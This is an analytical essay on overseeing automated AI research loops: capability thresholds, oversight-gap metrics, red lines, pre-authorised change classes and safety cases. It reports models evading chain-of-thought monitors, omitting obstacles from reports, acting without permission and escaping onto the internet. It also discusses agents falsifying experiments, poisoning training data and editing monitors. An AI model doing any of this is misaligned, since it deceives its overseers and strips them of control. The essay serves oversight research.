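The Critical level has a leading indicator and a lagging one. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months. By the time OpenAI had confirmed this, it could have built three or more further generations, so the leading indicator matters much more. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the framework's self-improvement category, criticises OpenAI for never explaining how such an agent would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

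It is also unclear how OpenAI would test for the Critical level in self-improvement. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, includes tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but the only self-improvement tests it lists for a specific level are for High. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary. A company can reasonably leave some details open for a system that doesn't exist yet, but without a test it can't know when to settle them.

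Anthropic's threshold has a different weakness. The May 2025 version of its policy tested whether a year had brought, or would bring, as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. A company could meet that test by buying enough chips. The newer condition that the acceleration be attributable to AI excludes this case, but it requires Anthropic to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI help. METR found a probable twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, but much of that estimate remains uncertain.

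Google DeepMind's pair of thresholds avoids some of this by separating what a model has done from what it could do. The acceleration threshold is met only after use of the model has sped up progress, so it can't give advance warning. The automation threshold could give early warning if someone tests the model before teams start handing their work to it. But it is so high that a model doing nine tenths of every team's work would not meet it, even though people would then have little part in the research.

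All these policies assess models, but researchers can switch models. On August 7, OpenAI placed extra restrictions on work with Astra because of preliminary evidence about its cyber capabilities. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI considers this consistent with researchers moving their work to models the restrictions did not cover.

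GPT-6.2 Sol is below the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Astra is above it, but thezvi notes that the two score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, despite substantial differences on other tests. If a rule restricted only Astra, OpenAI could run much of its research loop on Sol. A threshold for a loop would therefore have to be based on its models, agents and permissions together.

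### The oversight gap

In March 2026, researchers at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, proposed a broader set of measures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe fourteen metrics and argue that none is enough by itself. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated results for errors. The oversight gap is then a difference:

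oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a week that a person ought to review, and its staff properly review 700, leaving a gap of 300. If the company hires enough reviewers to handle all 1,000 but a deadline keeps the new hires on other work, the gap is still 300. The paper therefore separates the capacity for oversight from the oversight that people actually carry out. A company that reports only the size of its safety team or the quality of its monitoring tools has described only its capacity.

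Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Agents produce extensive logs, and a company can monitor agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for human employees. Agents may also take over routine work and leave people more time for review. But they produce more work to check, and researchers who do less of the work themselves may lose expertise. If progress speeds up, each decision to train another model also matters more, because the next model may be a larger jump in capability.

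Some metrics would show a problem much earlier than others. A company could record which actions its AI systems may take without permission, how often they make or inform high-stakes decisions, and how researchers divide their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider these the most feasible starting points for oversight, and all of them could change before any harm occurs. Counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process takes more work. Retrospective studies of how well oversight functioned take the most work and can only find failures that have already happened, but they come closest to directly measuring the gap. A company that adopted only the easiest metrics would know that the work needing review was growing, but not how many errors got through.

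Other metrics concern how much of the research is automated. They include the number of human researchers, how computing power is divided between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. Several can be compared between safety and capabilities research. For instance, staff surveys could show whether AI helps the people building more powerful models more than it helps the people trying to control them. If it does, safety research could fall behind even if AI makes every researcher more productive.

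Some of this information is commercially sensitive. The paper suggests that companies might share it only with auditors or key officials, and that governments could set up confidential reporting and publish industry-wide totals. Outsiders could estimate headcounts and the distribution of computing power from public sources. These estimates would be a useful check, but they wouldn't show how often an AI system decided to launch a training run.

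In late November, OpenAI moved some way towards the same idea. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This could matter quite soon, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its own work.

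### Two measures that disagree

OpenAI's figures for 2026 show how the choice of metric can determine when special rules begin. Suppose that in May a government had adopted two triggers for the company. One would be met when agent work per researcher had grown tenfold, and the other when the company's models were improving twice as fast as before.

By October, agent work per researcher had grown elevenfold, so the first trigger would have been met. The second would still have been far off. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's frontier models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimated the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but even that difference may be an artefact, because the two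 figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

One possible explanation is that most of the extra agent work added little. Agents may have been waiting for computing power or running experiments that a good researcher would have skipped. Or the work may have been valuable but not yet reflected in the index, because the index measures finished models and the agents in October were working on future ones. A government that slowed research would be overreacting if the work added little, but one that waited for the index to change would act too late if the work was valuable.

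Under either explanation, elevenfold growth in agent work is a reason to examine oversight, because people have more activity to supervise. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, through hiring and existing staff changing focus. This figure doesn't measure how much agent work people reviewed, and it covers a different period, but it gives no reason to think that human attention grew elevenfold. The sensible response to the first trigger would be to inspect how the company checks its agents' work. Restrictions on the pace of research should require evidence about that pace.

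### The trouble with red lines

Researchers who work on these systems disagree about whether fixed limits are a good idea. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and all took place in August and September 2025.

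Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers were. Participants split over whether regulators should set red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that, when crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Almost all of them favoured measures based on transparency.

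These interviews are good evidence of the arguments that informed researchers make, but weaker evidence of how common those arguments are. Only 14% of the people invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. People who worry about automated research may also have been keener to discuss it. The interviews took place before the Hugging Face attack, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

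The participants' expectations about secrecy are relevant to where a red line could go. Seventeen of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. One participant, a startup founder, doubted that companies could hold models back, since they have to keep showing investors revenue growth. If he is wrong, a company could cross a red line with a model that no outsider had tested.

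The main objection to red lines is that a line precise enough to enforce tends not to match the danger it is meant to prevent. Field and colleagues quote the Beijing consensus statement on AI safety: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Read literally, this rule might miss a loop in which one model improves another. If "improve itself" included any contribution to a successor, the rule would cover thousands of routine tasks a day, too many for people to approve carefully.

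OpenAI's High level, which measures how useful a model is to researchers, has a similar problem. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, describes one danger: a model could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or giving misleading accounts of experiments. The damage might look like ordinary work. Usefulness matters here because people give more access to a model that helps them more. But a model just below High could do the same damage if a company trusted it with the same jobs.

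Thresholds can also drift over time. OpenAI's condition compares the help a researcher gets today with what was available in 2024, and the comparison will get harder as fewer people remember how they worked without agents. Companies may also train models towards the tests that define a threshold, or stop just short of it. They could do this without bad faith, because a research team that knows exactly which score will bring extra security reviews has an ordinary reason to prefer a slightly lower one.

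The usual answer is to use several imperfect indicators and review them on a schedule. Chan, Padarath and colleagues argue for combining metrics because a rise in either AI involvement in high-stakes decisions or observed defects in AI-generated work might be harmless on its own, but a simultaneous rise in both would be a serious concern.

Using several indicators and requiring at least two to signal a problem can catch more problems than a single indicator, with fewer false alarms. Suppose that each of four indicators has a 60% chance of detecting a real problem and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. A single indicator misses 40% of problems. If any one of the four is enough to raise an alarm, only about 3% of problems escape, but false alarms occur 34% of the time. If the rule requires at least two, it catches 82% of problems and gives false alarms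 about 5% of the time. A rule could therefore have two stages, with one signal leading to a light inspection and two leading to a more demanding response.

Real indicators would do worse, because their errors aren't independent. If a company uses the same AI classifier to judge how much work its agents lead and how often they succeed, one flaw in the classifier distorts both figures. Having several indicators also makes it easier for a company to choose the reassuring one. Writing down beforehand which combinations of results require which response would limit this, but it would bring back some of the rigidity that people dislike in red lines.

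A yearly review would be of little use if a loop began doubling the quality of its software every few weeks, so a large change in any indicator should bring the next review forward. With that provision, reviewing several indicators is clearly better than having no threshold, and better than having a single fixed one for deciding when to look more closely. But a review can always end in a decision to keep watching, so somebody still has to set in advance the levels that would trigger the most expensive responses.

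### What companies cannot settle by measuring themselves

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI had crossed its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, listed what the model had done, including using a previously unknown vulnerability to escape onto the internet. He said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view was that the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gave an attacker deep control of an operating system. More data of the same kind would not have settled the dispute, because everyone was already judging the same incident, and OpenAI was interpreting a threshold it had written itself.

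A company may consider its rivals' actions when it interprets its own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it said it might release even a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. The change is defensible because holding back does less good when the same danger is already public, but a threshold that depends on what competitors release will be weakest during a race.

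Outside tests can give different results from a company's own. OpenAI's biological tests suggested very little progress between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Self-improvement has had less outside testing. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that it was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide when a company has crossed a threshold. Even if companies kept that decision, outside tests would show how much the results depended on who ran them.

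Publishing more figures helps only if someone can check them. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

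Even honest figures and full access would not establish how much of a company's progress was due to AI. To say that AI doubled the speed of progress, a company would have to know how fast it would have moved with the same staff and chips but no AI help, which it cannot observe. Controlled trials that give AI tools to only some researchers could measure the effect on particular tasks, but not on a whole research programme, because its teams share code, computing power and ideas. One company's figures also could not reveal the industry-wide feedback in Burtsev's model.

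## Which changes may the loop make without asking a human?

A company that puts its research loop under special rules must still decide what the loop may do on its own. The strictest answer so far came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. The first of five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that is "able to" copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners for research on neural networks, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

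The full text covers a loop in which one model improves another, because it also applies to creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". The shortened version quoted by Field and colleagues seemed to miss this case.

The phrase "able to" makes the red line strict. A model with the access it needs to start a training run is able to improve itself even if it never does, so a company can comply only by withholding that access. The "assistance" requirement is easy to meet, because writing a high-level prompt, as people do at Anthropic's level AL4, could count even if the person understood little of the work. The red line therefore depends mostly on what counts as approval.

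IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers to demonstrate to national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines. A developer can hardly do this until somebody has defined what counts as approval.

### What makes approval meaningful

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. If each proposed only one change a day and a careful review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 10,000 hours a day, or full-time work for 1,250 people. A tenth of that staff could spend two minutes on each change.

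Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) start from the Beijing red line in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* and observe that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, and its authors work at institutions including Redwood Research in the United States and Tsinghua University in China.

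At a minimum, the reviewer must be able to refuse a change. The reviewer needs enough time to examine it, enough understanding to judge it, and some source of information other than the agent that wrote it. The company should have evidence that the reviewer understands such changes well enough. Agents must also wait for the reviewer's answer before applying the change. If they apply changes immediately and then notify a person, that person is doing an audit, which can be useful but comes too late for changes that nobody can undo.

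Clymer and colleagues recommended four safeguards rather than settling on a rule for approving individual changes. They said two of the safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. A company has reached that point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

By then, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe. Records alone are not enough for this, so staff should also inspect training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage. They should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems.

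Developers should also have tools that detect serious misuse of computing power, such as an unauthorised training run or a large amount of work on evading oversight. These tools have to work even when agents try to subvert them. Developers need a plan for restricting the agents or shutting them down if the tools find something suspicious.

The other two safeguards have a later deadline, which may never arrive. Clymer and colleagues set it at the point where agents could quickly, for example within a year, become capable of disrupting key government institutions or killing tens of millions of people. The agents would have to be able to do this with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power used for frontier training. By then, developers should be rapidly telling their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks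 from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only internally. They should also have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing their software and to stop AI systems from copying it out.

The four safeguards make human control possible, but they do not specify which changes a person must approve. A company could adopt all four and still let its loop rewrite code, data and training goals overnight, provided its staff understood the safety-critical parts. The safeguards also take time to build, and the paper estimates that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. A company that began when the paper appeared in April 2025 would therefore not be ready before spring 2027.

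### Approving a kind of change in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Retraining can improve a device that uses machine learning, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

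The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise what it asks of manufacturers. A plan has the same three parts as in the December 2024 version:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
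2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan allows the maker to retrain the software to work faster, as long as it still finds enough of the real lesions and does not flag too much healthy tissue. A retrained version is 20% faster and equally accurate, so the maker can introduce it and only has to record the change. If the maker later wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it needs to submit a new application, because the plan does not mention doses and the change could affect safety.

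Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, since replaced), a maker promises in its plan to record any change that fails its tests and not to introduce it. The maker may test again only if the failure was unrelated to the plan. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and the agency can seize it. But the FDA was willing to consider changes that software makes with no human step, and suggested that makers clearly limit the range of these changes. This is much more permissive than the Beijing red line, although the device stays within a use that the regulator has already examined.

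The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar mechanism. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system that has passed its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) needs a new one after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

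The EU mechanism can be weaker in practice. The FDA reviews every plan before authorising it, whereas for many high-risk systems under the AI Act the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. In those cases, perhaps nobody outside the company will have checked the list of permitted changes. Both mechanisms show how a regulator can approve a kind of change once instead of approving each instance, though neither was designed for research inside an AI company.

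### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A device maker can list its changes in advance because it knows what it wants to improve, whereas a company runs a research loop largely to find improvements that nobody has thought of. The FDA also discourages long speculative lists. In its 2024 draft guidance for all devices, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the agency asked for "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can test.

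A plan for a research loop could specify where a discovery may take effect without describing the discovery itself. For example, "any rewrite of this code that gives the same results in less time" covers methods that nobody has invented yet. The plan would define each class of change by the part of the system it touches, the tests it must pass, the largest effect it may have, and whether the company can undo it.

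This works less well as the system becomes more general, a problem the FDA now faces. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), these devices are harder to confine to their intended use because they can change through the underlying model, the prompts, the guardrails or the way the parts work together. Another company may also own the model and update it on its own schedule. The options under consideration range from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation before making it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

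The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For a research loop, that trade would be reasonable when the company can reverse the change, but poor for a new model, because the model may have written code and generated training data for several other models before anyone notices a problem.

Small changes also add up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many incremental improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. A loop could therefore transform a model through changes that each looked unimportant.

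Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions in a test, and a change passes if it lowers that rate by no more than 0.5% of its previous value. Fifty changes in a row could each pass and together bring the rate down to about 74%. The FDA guarded against this kind of drift by asking makers to compare a modified device with both the previous version and the original. A research loop would need both comparisons, plus a limit on the total change since a person last approved the system.

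Tests are also easier to trust when the system being tested has no part in them. A device maker keeps its test images away from the software during training, but in a research loop, agents may write the training data, build the test and report the result. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents with misaligned goals could falsify the results of safety experiments. Approving a class of changes therefore makes sense only if the loop cannot alter the tests for that class.

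Proof would be safer than testing, but it is impractical for trained networks. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better than continuing to search for alternatives. The proof needs a formal description of the program, its hardware and its surroundings, which nobody can write for a network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Researchers usually find out whether a change to training helps by trying it. A proof would also show only that the change served the goal as written. Proof may still be useful for small pieces of ordinary code, where engineers can sometimes prove that a new version always gives the same output as the old one.

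### Six changes, sorted

In the earlier example, a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long mathematical proofs. Its loop proposes six changes, which the company sorts into three classes. Some are pre-authorised, meaning a person has already approved that kind of change, along with its limits and tests. Others need a person's approval each time, and the loop is not allowed to make the rest at all. The sorting below is an illustration, and others would be defensible.

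| Proposed change | Class | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Pre-authorised | Same results as the old code on a fixed set of runs |
| New training data | Pre-authorised | An approved source, with answers that a computer can check |
| New reward | Approval each time | Review of the behaviour it would encourage |
| Edits to monitoring | Forbidden to the loop | People decide on and install any edits |
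| Larger computing budget | Approval each time | A fixed new ceiling with an end date |
| New successor model | Approval each time | One approval before training and another before it joins the research |

Faster training code is the easiest change to pre-authorise. The company can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the results, and go back to the old version if something breaks. But if the new code is 25% faster, the same machines can do 25% more training, so the gain should count towards the computing budget.

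It is harder to decide whether the loop may add new training data without asking a human. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems are already creating or selecting better training data for their successors. A person could not read all of it. Yet Clymer and colleagues list synthetic data as a route for sabotage, since agents could embed dangerous knowledge or goals in large volumes of it. Spot checks are a weak defence. If one example in 10,000 is poisoned and a reviewer reads 500 at random, the reviewer has about a 5% chance of finding a poisoned one.

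The company therefore keeps the class narrow. It pre-authorises mathematical problems in a fixed format whose answers a separate program can check. The loop may use them only in small experiments until someone approves the next full model. A person would have to approve each example of how an AI system should respond to people, because no program can check whether it teaches the right values.

A reward is the score that training pushes a model to increase. Changing it changes what the model learns to do, and the effects are difficult to test in advance. A reward for shorter proofs might teach the model to skip steps, and every score the company tracked could still improve. A person therefore has to think about what a new reward would encourage before the loop adopts it.

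However, a strict rule about rewards could bring back the original queue of approval requests, because each new training environment has its own way of scoring answers and AI tools can generate thousands of environments. The company could treat environments that compare answers with a known solution as new data, and require approval only for a new kind of scoring, such as another model's rating of a proof's clarity. People will sometimes dispute where the boundary lies, and the loop should ask a human when in doubt.

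A computing budget is unusual because a person can set it sensibly without understanding every experiment. Agents can divide the approved amount between projects but need permission to exceed it. The limit also helps contain mistakes about which other changes need approval, since a harmful change that is wrongly allowed can use only the machines already available. Clymer and colleagues include compute limits on experiments among the tools for detecting misuse.

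Changes to monitoring belong in the forbidden class because all the other permissions rely on it. An agent that could edit the monitor could hide a forbidden training run and report that everything was in order. Clymer and colleagues compare the danger to Stuxnet, malicious software that concealed its code from Iranian scientists. If agents compromised a development server in the same way, the company would no longer know what its machines were running.

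The ban only stops the loop from putting an edit to a monitor into effect. Agents can still report weaknesses and suggest fixes, and staff can use a separate model, with no access to the loop's work, to help write the new version. People may be unable to improve a monitor fast enough without AI help, which would leave the company with outdated monitors just as its models were getting better at evading them. Using staff and a separate model is slower than letting the loop make the change, and the company might reasonably pause the affected research while it repairs a serious weakness.

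The ban also has to cover indirect effects. For example, a faster training method could produce a model whose written reasoning people can no longer follow. The monitor would then stop working even though nobody had changed it. Every pre-authorised change should therefore have to pass a test of whether the existing monitors still work on the resulting model. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers to assess how a change affects the rest of the device.

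A successor model needs two human approvals, even if the loop builds it entirely from pre-authorised changes. The Beijing scientists named this case, and it is the point at which many small improvements become a system with new abilities. The first approval covers the main training run. The second comes before the finished model takes over any research, because its abilities may differ from what people expected when they approved the training.

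The old permissions should lapse at that point too. An authorised plan for a medical device applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with, so the maker must establish the plan again after a significant change outside it. Similarly, a company may have trusted one model to rewrite training code because its engineers knew what kinds of mistakes that model made, but they don't yet know this about its successor.

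A company that updates a model continuously may never have an obvious successor to approve. It could instead require new approval after a fixed amount of further training, or when the model's test scores exceed those of the last approved version by a set amount. Either rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would prevent the company from avoiding the decision by never renaming the model.

Sorting changes this way makes careful review possible. If the loop proposed 2,000 changes in a week and 97% belonged to a pre-authorised class, people would have to decide on the other 60. At two hours each, that would take 120 hours, or about three full-time reviewers. The result depends heavily on the 97%, which is an assumption. Nobody has published the real figure for a frontier company.

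This system also depends on putting each change in the right class. An agent should not classify its own proposals, because it could describe a new reward as a data update or split a large change into twenty small ones. Access controls are more reliable than labels. If the loop's accounts cannot write to the monitoring system, an agent cannot edit that system by mislabeling the change. By default, the loop should ask a human about any change that doesn't fit a class, which is roughly how the FDA treats device changes outside a plan.

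### Who may change the sorting

A loop that could move its own changes into the pre-authorised class would have no real limits, so reclassifying changes belongs in the forbidden class. Agents may supply evidence for a revision, but people should make the decision. The research team that wants the revision should not decide alone, since it gains the most from shorter approval queues. The company should keep a single current list of which changes belong in each class, and record who changed it and why.

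The FDA generally expected to review any change to an authorised plan as part of a new application, because such a change would usually have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness. It allowed a simpler kind of application in some cases where well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. An AI company could similarly widen the class of pre-authorised changes that make code faster fairly quickly, since comparing two programs is familiar engineering, but it might be much slower to pre-authorise any kind of reward.

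Tightening the rules should be easier than loosening them. If a reviewer finds that a pre-authorised change has damaged an experiment, she should be able to suspend that whole class of changes the same day and explain afterwards. Suspending changes causes some delay, but loosening the rules can expose the company to thousands of unreviewed changes within a week, so it should require evidence and a second opinion.

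A company will often want to loosen the rules because its reviewers rarely reject anything. Suppose they have individually approved 300 changes of one kind and later found no harm from any of them. The failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At 2,000 changes a week, a 1% rate would mean 20 harmful ones. That might be acceptable for code the company can restore in minutes, but not for data that goes straight into the next model.

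The record could also be clean because nobody looked closely. A reviewer might approve all 300 changes whether they had two minutes or two hours for each, and the company's logs would show the same 300 signatures.

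## What must be shown before a loop is started or enlarged?

Before a company starts or enlarges a research loop, somebody should have to argue, with evidence, that the whole arrangement is safe enough. Three hundred signatures on individual changes can't show this, because the danger may come from the model itself, from its permissions, or from the way many changes combine.

Engineers call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI companies. It counts training as part of development, so a developer would have to explain why a model is safe enough to build as well as to release.

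### From claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough that evidence could refute it. In the proofs example, the company might claim that a named model can run experiments on mathematical proofs for four weeks, with a fixed computing budget and no internet access, at an acceptably low risk of serious harm. The claim "our research loop is safe" would be useless because nobody could say what would refute it.

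The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The company could argue that the model will not attempt anything seriously harmful, that the controls around it would stop it if it did, and that people would notice in time to step in. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as behavioural tests, attempted break-ins and a record of planted attacks that the monitors caught.

Reviewers should spend much of their time on the links between the evidence and the claims. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of attempting serious harm, and containment and monitoring each fail 1% of the time. If these three events are independent, the chance of undetected harm is one in a million. But if a model that escapes containment can also switch off the monitor, monitoring fails whenever containment does, and the chance is one in 10,000.

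Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is examining a real argument of this kind at OpenAI. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

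The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If subversive reasoning were undetectable, a clean record of internal use would prove little.

### What a case for a research loop has to cover

Apollo's claims cover the model's behaviour and part of the monitoring. A case for a research loop also has to cover containment and the reliability of the research.

Ordinary lapses in behaviour matter more in research than in conversation. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. A research agent with the same habits could report an experiment it never ran.

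Containment limits what the model can reach, and monitoring is meant to detect when it reaches further. Both can work perfectly while the loop produces false results. For example, an agent might report that new training data cuts proof errors by 8% after accidentally copying some of the test problems into that data. Neither safeguard would catch the mistake, and the company would rely on the false result when building its next model.

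To show that the research is reliable, a company could have people rerun a random sample of experiments from scratch and score the results on problems the agents have never had access to. It could also plant errors and count how many the loop finds. Safety research needs a larger sample than other work, because a false result there might convince the company that a broken monitor works.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

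In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted to do smaller runs first to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

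OpenAI turned this into a general proposal on September 28. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as the long-term aim. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make these as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could see at the previous level. The same problem limits what the smaller runs in August could show about the largest one.

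The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Agents and people should check the training data and fix any tasks that a model can pass by cheating. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommends using partly trained versions of a model to attack the company's own sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where that model will run. Agent transcripts should be stored where nobody can edit them.

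OpenAI also wants a member of another team to write a dissent to each case, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn. The dissenter should look for holes in the case and estimate the risk independently. The training team has to respond before senior leaders review the case. The company should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new security flaw later undermines the case.

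IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants to be able to find every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including the data it generated and the work it graded. This guideline is especially useful for a loop because, without such records, a company could shut down a misaligned model and keep training on its output.

thezvi thinks that carrying out the full list would put OpenAI miles ahead of current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about arguing by enumeration, since a list of known risks leaves out those that nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if the safeguards blocked it or the model gave up. That seems right. A blocked attempt is good news about containment, but it is strong evidence against the claim that the model wouldn't try.

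Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, thinks AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation, and fix problems only after they emerge. OpenAI blames this gap mainly on the technology, whereas Robinson blames the culture. A written case would help with the culture only if the company were willing to delay a run because the case was weak.

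The proposal's scope is also too narrow for research loops. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. OpenAI could therefore follow every guideline during training without anyone making a case for the loop that the finished model joins.

### A review between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) describes three stages in a model's life, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. During external deployment, it also has to protect against misuse by customers.

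The evidence needed changes when a model moves from training to internal deployment. In its report on the November document, IT之家 says that OpenAI's frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet and have several layers of isolation. After a model enters internal deployment, staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. A case that rested mostly on isolation during training would no longer hold once staff had given the model this access.

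For a research loop, the review before internal deployment is the most important of these because it is the last point at which people can examine a model before it works on its successor's code and data. But a loop can grow a great deal during internal deployment without reaching another stage boundary, for instance when agents gain permission to launch training runs.

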